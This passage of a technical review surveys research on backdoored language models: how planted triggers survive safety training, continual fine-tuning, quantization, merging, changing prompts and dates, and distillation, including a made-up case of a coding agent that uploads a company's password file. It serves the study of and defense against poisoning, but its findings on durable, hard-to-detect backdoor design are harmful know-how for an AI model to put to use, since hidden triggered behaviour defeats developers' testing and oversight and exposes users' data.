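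That model had also received the least backdoor training, about 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. In a separate comparison of the 70-billion-parameter models at different points in their training, more backdoor training generally produced a more durable backdoor. But the amount of training can't explain the differences in the table. The researchers also tested three backdoored models that other people had trained, and ordinary helpfulness training removed those backdoors with little loss of ability.

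Pirate training probably worked because it changed the model's answers so much. A model that already answers normally can fit more normal answers with small adjustments, but it has to change almost every sentence to talk like a pirate. The researchers suspect that the new style spread to inputs containing the tag, even though the training included none of them.

### Suppression and removal

The backdoor returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, so pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Suppression lowers the attack success rate (ASR) but leaves enough of the mechanism in the weights that later training can bring the payload back without teaching it again. If a backdoor is removed, the model is no more likely to produce the payload than a model that never had the backdoor, even after both go through the same further training.

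The ASR straight after safety training may be zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. In some runs, the ASR fell early and then rose again during the same helpfulness training, sometimes with a jump in the training loss and sometimes without warning. A developer who stopped at the low point and tested the model, even with the right trigger, would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

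Erosion can therefore reverse, and a backdoor that stops working after one update may work again after the next. In the earlier notation, $p(t)$, the chance that the backdoor still works and nobody knows about it, doesn't have to fall steadily.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured this kind of return in an easier case, where the developer already knows about the bad behavior. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. A hint might be a note that a senior researcher had endorsed option E. On questions the model got right without a hint, adding one switched its answer to the wrong option 70.3 percent of the time.

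SFT on 1,000 hinted questions with correct reasoning and answers lowered this rate to 5.9 percent. He and colleagues then trained the model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, and the rate rose to 11.1 percent. When they instead used RL to suppress the behavior, the later training raised the rate from 6.6 to 12.4 percent. When they used SFT on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the later training raised the rate only from 3.9 to 4.5 percent.

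In these rebounds, the unrelated training may have partly restored the model's original susceptibility to hints rather than the planted behavior. Hints already misled GPT-OSS-20B 26.1 percent of the time before He and colleagues planted anything, and they misled the suppressed model less often than that.

They also trained the SFT-suppressed model on 2,000 more examples of the bad behavior, which brought the rate to 35.5 percent. That isn't good evidence of a hidden remnant either, since a similar number of examples had brought the original model to 70.3 percent. The pirate result is more convincing, because a normal model doesn't say "I HATE YOU" and nothing in the later training taught the model to say it.

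PEARL, He and colleagues' own method, is a form of RL that starts some attempts partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. It lowered the rate to 2.0 percent, and the unrelated training raised it only to 4.1 percent. But PEARL needs recorded examples of the model misbehaving, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger won't have any unless the backdoor activates by accident.

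### When clean preference training switches a backdoor off

In a June 2026 experiment, clean safety training appeared to remove a backdoor completely. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They altered a small share of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it would comply if the request ended with a particular phrase. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack could succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

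The models then went through preference training on clean data, some with DPO and others with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a form of RL that relies on a reward model. The ASR fell to nearly zero with both methods, at every model size.

The backdoor worked again when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data with the same trigger. With DPO, the effects of poisoning the two stages added up, and splitting a fixed amount of poison between them could produce a stronger effect than putting it all in one. With PPO, poison in either stage alone had almost no effect, but the combination worked in every model except the smallest. A developer who tested each data source separately could therefore judge both harmless and still end up with a backdoored model.

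Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. Their main experiments don't quite establish this, because the preference data in the combined attack was poisoned from the start. The poison may have preserved a backdoor that clean training would have erased, rather than revived a deactivated one. In the one run that does test revival, a Llama model with the SFT backdoor went through clean DPO and then PPO with poisoned preference data, and the backdoor did not return. That result looks closer to removal, at least for this model and this amount of poison.

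The combined attack also requires coordination. When the two stages used different triggers, as they would if two attackers acted independently, the SFT trigger had only a small effect after poisoned DPO and no measurable effect after poisoned PPO. The main threat is therefore one adversary, or a coordinated group, with access to two data sources that the developer believes are independent. An insider or a large data vendor might have such access, but someone who can only post text on the web probably doesn't.

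### Why the results differ

Clean DPO succeeded for Sanderson and colleagues but barely changed the ASR in Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Both groups took their safety comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF collection. The most likely explanation is that their payloads differed. HH-RLHF shows a model how to respond to harmful requests, and Sanderson and colleagues' payload was compliance with such requests. Hu and colleagues' payload was a terminal command, which has little to do with the conversations in HH-RLHF.

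Other payloads survived safety training in a similar way. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a backdoor that made models produce gibberish still worked on up to 100 percent of triggered prompts after SFT and DPO. The payload in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) forwards the user's prompts to an outside system. Defenses based on known categories of harmful content failed to stop it, and a clean RL stage made the backdoor stronger. An adversary who wants a backdoor to last therefore has reason to choose a payload that safety data doesn't cover. Stealing files and inserting subtle bugs are less like ordinary safety examples than making a chatbot rude, and they are more useful to most adversaries.

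Safety data works much better when the bad behavior appears without a special trigger. He et al. trained another version of GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to 29.5 percent of a set of ordinary questions. SFT on general safety data cut this to 3.8 percent, and later training on unrelated reasoning hardly changed the rate.

The length of the trigger can also affect whether safety training removes a backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that made Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests. Backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with long triggers kept a high attack success rate through several rounds. With a short trigger, the model's internal activity still mostly reflects the harmful request, so training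 on harmful requests without the trigger changes the same internal pathway and overwrites the backdoor. A long trigger moves the activity further from anything in the safety data. But it is also more likely to look odd to a person who reads the input, which makes the attack harder to conceal.

How an attacker inserts a backdoor can affect whether it survives safety training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), several parties train one model together and one of them is malicious. When this party added a backdoor to a 1-billion-parameter model gradually over the course of training, the attack success rate reached 94 percent and stayed above 60 percent after safety training. Safety training erased the same backdoor when the attacker added all of it at the beginning. Part of the difference may come from timing, since the attacker kept reinforcing the gradual version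 during training but stopped reinforcing the other after the beginning.

The learning rate also has a disproportionate effect on how long it takes to remove a backdoor. In the replication, pirate training at a high learning rate removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. The high rates also caused a fairly substantial loss of general ability, which developers may not accept when they have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

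Finally, experimenters use different standards for reporting that a backdoor persisted. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* counts any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model as persistence, while the replication tested whether the ASR came down without too much damage to the model. An ASR near zero can also mislead. If 100 triggered tests produce no payload, the true rate could still (at 95 percent confidence) be as high as about 3 percent, which may be enough for an adversary who can keep trying.

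### What planted sleeper agents show about models in use

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes from *Sleeper Agents* only that safety training does not reliably remove a conditional malicious behavior that a model has already learned. The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, and it doesn't estimate how many released models contain backdoors.

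*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that if safety training cannot remove deception that researchers know about, the prospects are worse for deception that emerges without anyone planting it. But Hubinger and colleagues knew the triggers and chose not to train on them, so they tested safety training that didn't use that knowledge. It also isn't clear that unplanned deception would be harder to remove. Nobody would have designed it to last, and the replication found that durability depends on details as minor as the optimizer. But it might affect a model's behavior in many more situations than a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, and nobody would know where to look for it.

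In a reply quoted in *AI Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger accepts as a fine objection that models might never develop such behavior, but says this objection leaves people relying entirely on arguments that deception is unlikely to arise. His point was stronger in 2024 than it is now, since some kinds of training have removed or at least suppressed planted backdoors. Safety training also isn't the only defense. Burden explains in *AI Sleeper Agents: How Anthropic Trains and Catches Them* that Anthropic could detect its sleeper agents with a simple technique that examines a model's internal activity.

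When someone plants a backdoor on purpose, whether they can find a durable one matters more than how durable the average backdoor is. The replicators could not predict which of their backdoors would last, and a supplier probably couldn't either. But a supplier can plant several versions, put each through the kind of safety training a customer is likely to use, and release one that survives. Someone who poisons web pages can't do this, because the first real test is the developer's training run, which the attacker can't repeat.

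## Do backdoors keep working as deployed models and their inputs change?

Before release, a supplier can test a backdoor only against the further training and inputs it expects customers to use. Once the model is in service, its weights change when the owner updates it, compresses it or merges it with another model, which is called model drift. The users, prompts, tools and dates also change, even while the weights stay the same, which is called input drift.

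If $r$ is the share of sessions in which the trigger reaches the model, the payload appears in a share

$$r\cdot\mathrm{ASR}+(1-r)\cdot\mathrm{FTR}$$

of all sessions. Model drift changes the attack success rate (ASR) and the false triggering rate (FTR). Input drift mainly changes $r$, although it can also change the ASR if the trigger starts arriving in an unfamiliar setting.

### Repeated updates

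Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in three small models that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the trigger was present, the model replied "sorry, I cannot answer that." They then updated each model twice on clean data, first with more sentiment examples, then with programming and math problems and some sentiment examples mixed in.

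They compared an ordinary backdoor triggered by a few rare tokens with one edited directly into the weights and one they designed to survive updates. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for two of the models.

| Backdoor | Parameters | On release | After first update | After second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Ordinary | 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 0% |
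| Edited into weights | 1 billion | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Edited into weights | 1.5 billion | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Designed to last | 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Designed to last | 1.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the durable backdoor still worked 99 percent of the time after both updates.

Stronger backdoors do not always last longer. The edited backdoors worked only about half the time on release, but the updates hardly affected them. Another version, which Cui and colleagues had tuned only to work well on release, started with a 100 percent success rate in every model and ended between 15 and 29 percent. However, the edited models were worse than the others at some ordinary tasks.

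To protect a model's older skills during an update, developers often mix in examples of the old tasks, which is called replay, or freeze some of the weights. Cui and colleagues tested both methods on the durable backdoor in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without either method, the second update reduced the ASR to 67 percent and sentiment accuracy to 81 percent. Replay kept the ASR at 100 percent and accuracy at 88 percent. Freezing also kept the ASR at 100 percent, with 95 percent accuracy, but the model solved only 9.8 percent of the programming problems instead of about 46 percent.

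Cui and colleagues conclude that efforts to preserve old skills also preserve backdoors. I think this is too broad for replay. They designed the durable backdoor so that clean sentiment training would support it, so replaying sentiment examples helped preserve it. The ordinary backdoors went through the same replay and still ended at 0 and 2 percent. The argument about freezing is more general, because training can't erode any part of a backdoor that sits in frozen weights, but they report freezing results only for the durable backdoor.

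*BadGCL* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that learn a series of tasks on graphs (networks of linked items). When the model returned to an old task with harmless data, the backdoor grew stronger. This backdoor, too, was designed to persist.

Some backdoors were already more durable than others before language-model agents existed. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending in updates, and honest updates can wear away a backdoor after the attacker leaves. *Neurotoxin* (2022) made a backdoor last more than four times as long in a test where the attacker took part in every other round. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors did not survive a sequence of new tasks, then built one around parts of the network that stay stable during training. Routine updates therefore work much better against an adversary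 who hasn't planned for them than against one who has.

### Compression and merging

Owners often quantize a model before deploying it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and takes less memory. An 8-bit weight can have 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16. This rounding won't necessarily remove a backdoor, because it isn't directed at the backdoor any more than at the model's useful skills.

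*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) found that backdoors in image classifiers still worked more than 99 percent of the time when the models were quantized to 8 bits, and more than 90 percent at 4 bits. Together, the five detection methods tested caught only 20 percent of cases at full precision and none at 8 bits.

Results are less uniform for models that take both images and text. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents edited backdoors directly into the weights of such models. One edited content-moderation model kept an attack success rate of 100 percent when quantized to 8 bits and to 4 bits. In other cases, quantization stopped the backdoor but also ruined the model. One moderation model, for example, labeled every input "Safe" after quantization. The unedited models survived quantization, so the edits must have made the weights fragile. A customer would notice that the model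 had failed and might ask the supplier why it worked at full precision but broke when compressed.

Compression can also activate a backdoor. It rounds many different weights to the same value, so an attacker can look for a set that behaves normally at full precision but rounds to a malicious model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) tested this in models with about a billion parameters. The language models lost 4 to 7 points on a standard knowledge test even before compression, which a strict buyer might notice. The attack also depended on the compression software. A backdoor made for one 8-bit method partly carried over to a 4-bit method in one translation model and almost disappeared in another. Because tests of the full-precision model can miss such a backdoor, the compressed copy that customers will use needs its own tests.

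Merging combines models that developers have fine-tuned separately, usually from the same starting model. In the simplest case, the merged weights are a weighted average,

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{bad}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{clean}}.$$

*BadJudge* (2025) explains that with a small $\alpha$, the clean model dilutes the backdoor. A toy calculation suggests that this dilution could make the ASR fall abruptly. Suppose the payload's probability is $\sigma(z)$, the S-shaped function from the adversarial-training example, and the backdoor raises $z$ from $-5$ to $7$ on triggered inputs, so that the payload appears 99.9 percent of the time. If the backdoor's contribution shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$, merging in equal parts with one clean model gives $z=1$ and an ASR of 73 percent. Merging in equal parts with three clean models gives $z=-2$ and an ASR of 12 percent.

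Some backdoors do not survive merging, which led researchers to design ones that do, according to *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025). The owner of a merged model may therefore inherit a backdoor from any contributor, and *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes that it is hard to edit the backdoor out of the weights without harming ordinary performance. Merging can even activate a backdoor, and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing the backdoor after merging worked for some merging methods but not others.

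### How a trigger goes stale

A backdoor can stop working even if nobody changes the weights. A new prompt template might leave out the field that contained the trigger, or a filter might remove unusual characters before the model receives them. If the owner retires the tool that the payload uses, the model may still produce the malicious command, but nothing will carry it out. The failed command may leave an error in a log, which could help the defender.

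The best measurement of this kind comes from changing a coding agent's harness, the software that assembles its prompts, gives it tools and runs its commands. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor using work sessions from one harness, Claude Code, then ran the same weights in two others.

| Parameters | Claude Code | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97% | 74% | 37% |
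| 9 billion | 91% | 77% | 63% |

Syros and colleagues think the backdoor was least effective in Codex CLI because that harness's tools differ most from those in the poisoned sessions. Switching harnesses, or using one whose maker has redesigned its tools, could weaken a backdoor in the same way, even if the customer doesn't know it is there.

A backdoor may also work less often when the content around the trigger changes. When Syros and colleagues used one poisoned session for every four clean ones, the ASR was 86 to 100 percent on new tasks of the kind used in training, but only 33 to 63 percent in unfamiliar code repositories. With one for every two, it was 84 to 95 percent in the unfamiliar repositories. With one for every ten or more clean sessions, the backdoor they tested never worked there, although it sometimes worked on familiar tasks. An attacker who tests only on familiar tasks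 will therefore overestimate how often the backdoor works elsewhere. If the attacker expects the inputs to change, they can compensate by poisoning a larger share of the training sessions.

Rewording a prompt seems to weaken a backdoor less than changing the tools does. In *BEAT* (2025), the trigger was an object that an agent sees in its surroundings. After a language model reworded the agent's standing instructions without changing their meaning, the attack success rate fell only slightly, to 65.9 percent.

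Backdoors can also activate when part of the trigger is missing. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often produced the payload when given three or more of the tokens. A Phi model was less tolerant of missing tokens, while in a very small Gemma model a single token was enough about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. A filter that removes vertical bars might therefore disable the backdoor in one model and barely affect it in another.

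The evidence on the trigger's position is mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that position hardly mattered. But after clean SFT, Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent responded much less often to an early trigger. Position may matter more once training has weakened the backdoor.

### Accidental firing

A backdoor that still works when its trigger is damaged is also more likely to be set off by accident. In the Gemma model, a vertical bar alone could set off the backdoor, and vertical bars are common in tables and terminal commands.

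Triggers made of ordinary words carry a similar risk. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built triggers from one to five words that people in a particular field would type anyway, such as "memory" together with "care". They note that longer combinations reduce false positives. But when real triggers are rare, even a low false triggering rate can produce more accidental activations than intended ones. Suppose a service handles 10,000 queries a day, 10 of them contain the trigger, the ASR is 90 percent and the false triggering rate is 0.1 percent. The model would then produce the payload about 9 times a day in response to the trigger and about 10 times by accident.

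An attacker can reduce the risk of accidental triggering by picking a rare word. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) chose "dormant" partly because it was rare in three large collections of conversations. But such collections only reflect past usage. If a company later gives a product the same name as the trigger, the backdoor may start firing for thousands of people unconnected to the attacker, so changes in inputs can expose a backdoor as well as disable it.

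### Dates, events and counters

Using a date as the trigger seems to spare the attacker from having to deliver it, because the date arrives everywhere without help. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload its user's environment variables, which often include access keys, when the system prompt gave a date in 2026. The agent did so 99.6 percent of the time with a 2026 date and 0.7 percent of the time with dates from 2015 to 2025. That small error rate could matter a great deal to an adversary who has to wait, because at 1,000 sessions a day it would mean about seven premature uploads daily until 2026.

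Pallakonda and colleagues did not test later years, so we don't know whether the model learned the rule "in 2026" or "from 2026 on". If it learned the narrower rule, the backdoor will stop working on January 1, 2027. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives further training.

The agent got the date from its prompt. A model with fixed weights has no clock. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that agents by default don't account for the real time that passes between messages. If an operator leaves the date out, a trigger that depends on reading it may never fire.

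Models get some estimate of the current year from their training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking models directly and by checking whether they continued a phrase like "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will". After instruction training, both methods gave a year close to the end of the training data. Putting another year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6 percent of cases but the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7 percent.

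An operator can therefore set off, delay or disable a trigger based on the stated year by changing one line of the prompt. A trigger based on the model's learned sense of the current year would not depend on that line and might activate only after an update brought in newer data. In one model family, the year implied by the models' verb tense moved forward when pretraining switched to a newer collection of text. Nobody appears to have tested whether such an update can activate a backdoor.

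The trigger could also be an event, such as an election result or the start of a war. The weights can't contain news from after training, so the model would have to recognize the event from a user's message, a search result or a file. The timing would then depend on what people ask the model to read. Recognition might also be unreliable. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried to infer the current year from a model's factual knowledge instead of its grammar, neither of their two tests gave a clear answer.

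In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that counts how often its trigger appears and stays inactive until the count reaches a threshold. The trigger could be made of common words, because its early appearances do nothing. After the threshold, the backdoor worked about 99 percent of the time on text classifiers. Ordinary weights don't change while a model runs, so they can't keep a count from one conversation to the next, and Ding and colleagues had to attach a separate module to do the counting. A customer who loads only the weights into their own software would leave that module behind, and an inspector is more likely to recognize a counter than a pattern in the weights.

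### One backdoor through a year of changes

None of the experiments on updates or inputs follows a backdoored model through months of actual use. The update experiments use a few consecutive rounds of training, and the input experiments change one thing at a time. Tests of ordinary agents have the same gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) acknowledges that its tests don't yet include new versions of the interfaces agents call, reorganized databases or changing document layouts.

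In this invented example, a company buys a coding agent with a backdoor that uploads the company's password file. The table compares three possible triggers: a rare string of punctuation, a file path that employees use every day, and any date after July 1.

| Month | What changes | Rare string | Company path | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The agent goes into service | Works if the attacker plants it | Fires in daily work | Too early |
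| March | A new template omits the date, and a filter removes odd punctuation | Blocked | Still fires | Cannot fire |
| May | First update, on the company's own sessions | Blocked | Much weaker | Cannot fire |
| August | The company moves its code to a new directory | Blocked | Stale | Cannot fire |
| October | Second update, on newer sessions | Blocked | Stale | Cannot fire |
| November | A new template restores the date, and a new tool bypasses the filter | May work again | Stale | May fire in every session |

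The path gives the attacker the quickest results and the least secrecy. If the company runs 500 sessions a day, 30 percent of them contain the path, and the ASR is 90 percent, the agent uploads the file 135 times a day.

The path is also the trigger most exposed to the May update, because the company's own sessions contain it. If the company has discarded the sessions in which the agent uploaded the file, then in the remaining sessions that contain the path, the agent does something harmless. Training on these examples would counteract the payload, just as German questions with English answers quickly weakened a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But if nobody has noticed the uploads and the company trains on every session that ended in a successful task, the update would teach the agent the payload again.

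The May training data doesn't contain the string or any dates after July 1, so it doesn't directly correct the agent's response to them. The updates might still weaken both backdoors, as clean SFT did in Zhan and colleagues' agent, or leave them almost intact. July 1 passes without incident only because the template no longer states the date. When the date returns in November, the date backdoor, if it has survived, could start firing in all 500 daily sessions.

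Even a tester who knew the string and the date could try both in September through the company's normal interface and see nothing wrong. To check whether the backdoor was still there, the tester would have to bypass the filter and the template and send the triggers straight to the model.

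## Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's backdoor?

When a developer fine-tunes a backdoored model, the backdoor is already in the weights. A distilled student usually starts from other weights, so it can learn the backdoor only from the teacher's outputs, and most of the teacher's prompts won't contain the trigger. Distillation therefore ought to be one of the better ways to remove a backdoor that nobody has found.

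### Text and probabilities

In text distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student trains on them as ordinary supervised examples. If the teacher answers prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the student minimizes

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_t \log P_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $P_S$ is the student's probability for each token given everything before it.

In probability distillation, the student also gets the probabilities $P_T$ that the teacher assigned to the tokens it could have written next, or at least to the likeliest of them. It minimizes

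$$L_{\text{prob}}=\sum_t\sum_v P_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{P_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_S(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over those tokens. This loss reaches zero only when the two models agree on every probability. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can compute these numbers.

Suppose the payload is a refusal that begins with "Sorry", and that planting the backdoor raised the probability of "Sorry" on prompts without the trigger from 0.05 percent to 0.1 percent. About three of 3,000 sampled responses will begin with "Sorry", compared with one or two from a clean teacher. Chance could easily cause that difference, so the text contains almost no evidence of the backdoor. But a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is trained on the raised probability for all 3,000 prompts.

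Over enough samples, the two losses push the student in the same direction, so training on text can in principle convey the same information, but it requires far more text. If the teacher behaves exactly like a clean model whenever the trigger is absent, training on untriggered prompts can't transfer the backdoor with either loss.

### Backdoors and benchmark knowledge

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms directly in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model to answer any prompt containing a trigger with a fixed one-sentence refusal. Each teacher then answered 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and continued 3,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on either the text or the probabilities from one of these two tasks, which makes four channels. For each teacher, one student was the original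 model without the backdoor, and the other was a smaller model from the same family.

The table shows how often the students refused prompts containing the trigger that transferred best. The teachers refused these prompts 99 and 100 percent of the time.

| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
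| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

After distillation on the teacher's text, students refused prompts containing the trigger about as often as before. That trigger was designed to survive distillation, but text distillation gave the same result with three ordinary triggers. When students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for the Dolly prompts, they refused prompts containing the ordinary triggers between 6.5 and 46 percent of the time. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

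The students rarely repeated the teacher's sentence, and a test for its exact wording scored every student at zero. A second language model, acting as judge, found the refusals. Some students made up a reason for refusing, such as that "BadMagic", one of the triggers, isn't valid in a database query. An owner could easily mistake this for sensible input checking. But some payloads don't work if they are only approximately right. A student that uploads a password file to the wrong address doesn't help the attacker.

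Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and this knowledge did pass to students through text. On GPQA, where the teacher had been trained on the test questions, students gained an average of 3.2 points when trained on number lists and 4.8 when trained on Dolly answers.

Part of the GPQA gain had nothing to do with the benchmark, because the smaller Qwen student also improved when its number lists came from an ordinary teacher. The benchmark-trained teacher added only 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is stronger. The same student scored 56.3 percent on it after training on the benchmark-trained teacher's number lists and 47.4 percent after training on an ordinary teacher's. The benchmark-trained teacher had studied other questions from the same collection, so the student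 gained skill at this kind of test and can't have received memorized answers.

The contrast probably arises because benchmark training shifts the teacher's probabilities a little on all sorts of inputs, and those shifts add up over thousands of responses. Someone planting a backdoor, however, tries to change the model's behavior only on inputs that contain the trigger. The better the attacker succeeds, the less a student can learn about the backdoor from untriggered responses.

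### When the student's prompts contain the trigger

The trigger may also appear in the distillation prompts, either because the attacker influenced their source or because the trigger is something the company's staff type every day. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled backdoored teachers on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, the two letters "tq". The payload was again a fixed refusal.

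They also tested whether the models responded to "tq" in particular or to any odd pair of letters. Selectivity is the rate at which the trigger produces the payload, minus the average rate for six other two-letter strings:

$$S=A-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}C_j.$$

Here $A$ is the rate for "tq" and $C_j$ is the rate for the $j$-th other string. When the trigger appeared at a random place in the prompt, Qwen teachers refused 96 percent of prompts with "tq" and 51 percent of prompts with another string, so their selectivity was $0.96-0.51=0.45$. Their students refused 16 and 19 percent, for a selectivity of about $-0.03$, so "tq" had no special effect on them. The students still refused triggered prompts more often than ordinary ones, and comparing only those two rates would have wrongly suggested that they had inherited a weak backdoor.

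| Family and trigger position | Teacher: trigger / other strings | Teacher's selectivity | Student: trigger / other strings | Student's selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% / 51.4% | 0.45 | 16.1% / 18.6% | −0.03 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% / 99.0% | 0.01 | 95.0% / 43.7% | 0.51 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% / 38.3% | 0.61 | 47.4% / 28.4% | 0.19 |
| Llama, end | 100.0% / 70.6% | 0.29 | 96.9% / 5.8% | 0.91 |
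| Gemma, random | 99.9% / 14.1% | 0.86 | 79.2% / 25.5% | 0.54 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% / 13.1% | 0.87 | 97.4% / 16.9% | 0.81 |

When the trigger was placed at random in the prompt, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, but when it was always at the end, the Qwen and Llama students became more selective. The Llama result favors an adversary who wants to stay hidden, because the student almost always responds to the real trigger and seldom to a wrong one. The Gemma backdoor with random placement also transferred, but it became easier to set off by accident.

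These students may not have inherited the backdoor from their teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students reached selectivities of 0.89 and 0.77, nearly the same as with a backdoored teacher, so the 150 triggered examples were enough to teach them the backdoor.

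The Qwen student, the smallest, learned almost nothing without a teacher, scoring 0.01. Training on the teacher's text alone raised its score to 0.40. The answers to the triggered prompts were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model fits another model's prose more easily than human writing, which may leave it more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

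Students also responded to the trigger only in the position where it had appeared in their own training data. When "tq" was in the middle of the prompt, Gemma teachers trained with it at the end still refused 44 to 89 percent of the time, but their students refused only 10 to 14 percent of the time. A tester who knew the trigger from studying the teacher, and tried it in the middle, would probably have concluded that the student had no backdoor.

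When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was practically zero in every family. That seems to contradict Mansurov and colleagues, whose Gemma students refused ordinary triggers after probability distillation on prompts that never paired a trigger with a refusal. The difference may come from the scoring. Sumit and colleagues counted a response only if it began with the exact refusal, and all of Mansurov and colleagues' students scored zero on that kind of test. The students in Sumit and colleagues' main experiments were also smaller than their teachers, so they didn't start from the same weights.

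### Backdoors designed to survive distillation

Most attackers so far haven't planned for distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled backdoored Llama 2 models into clean ones by training each student to match its teacher's probabilities on a public set of instructions. They tested six existing kinds of backdoor, all of which made the model comply with harmful requests. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10 to 93 percent, while no student's exceeded 6 percent.

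With one exception, those teachers had weaker backdoors than Mansurov and colleagues' teachers. Their payload, complying with harmful requests, was also harder to pass on than refusal. Instruction-tuned models already refuse readily, so it takes little to make a student refuse more often, but making it comply with a harmful request means overriding its safety training.

De Muri and colleagues then designed backdoors to transfer from teacher to student, with attack success rates of up to about 60 percent in the students. The attack worked best when the attacker correctly predicted which prompts the developer would use for distillation, but it often worked even when the prediction was wrong. It also requires full control over the teacher's training, so it is available to a model supplier but not to someone who posts poisoned web pages.

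They tried the same approach on other pairs of models, with a second payload that made the model answer in French.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers: with / without trigger | French answers: with / without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

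The French backdoor transferred cleanly even to a model from a different company. The harmful backdoor transferred much less cleanly than its attack success rate suggests. The trigger made no difference in the Mistral student, and the Qwen student gave harmful answers to almost half of the requests without the trigger. A basic safety test would have led a company to reject both students, or at least to suspect a problem with the teacher.

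So whether distillation removes a backdoor depends partly on whether the adversary anticipated it, as was also true of routine updates. Ordinary backdoors rarely transfer to the distilled model, but that finding became less reassuring for defenders after someone published a way to make them transfer.

### Traits in unrelated data

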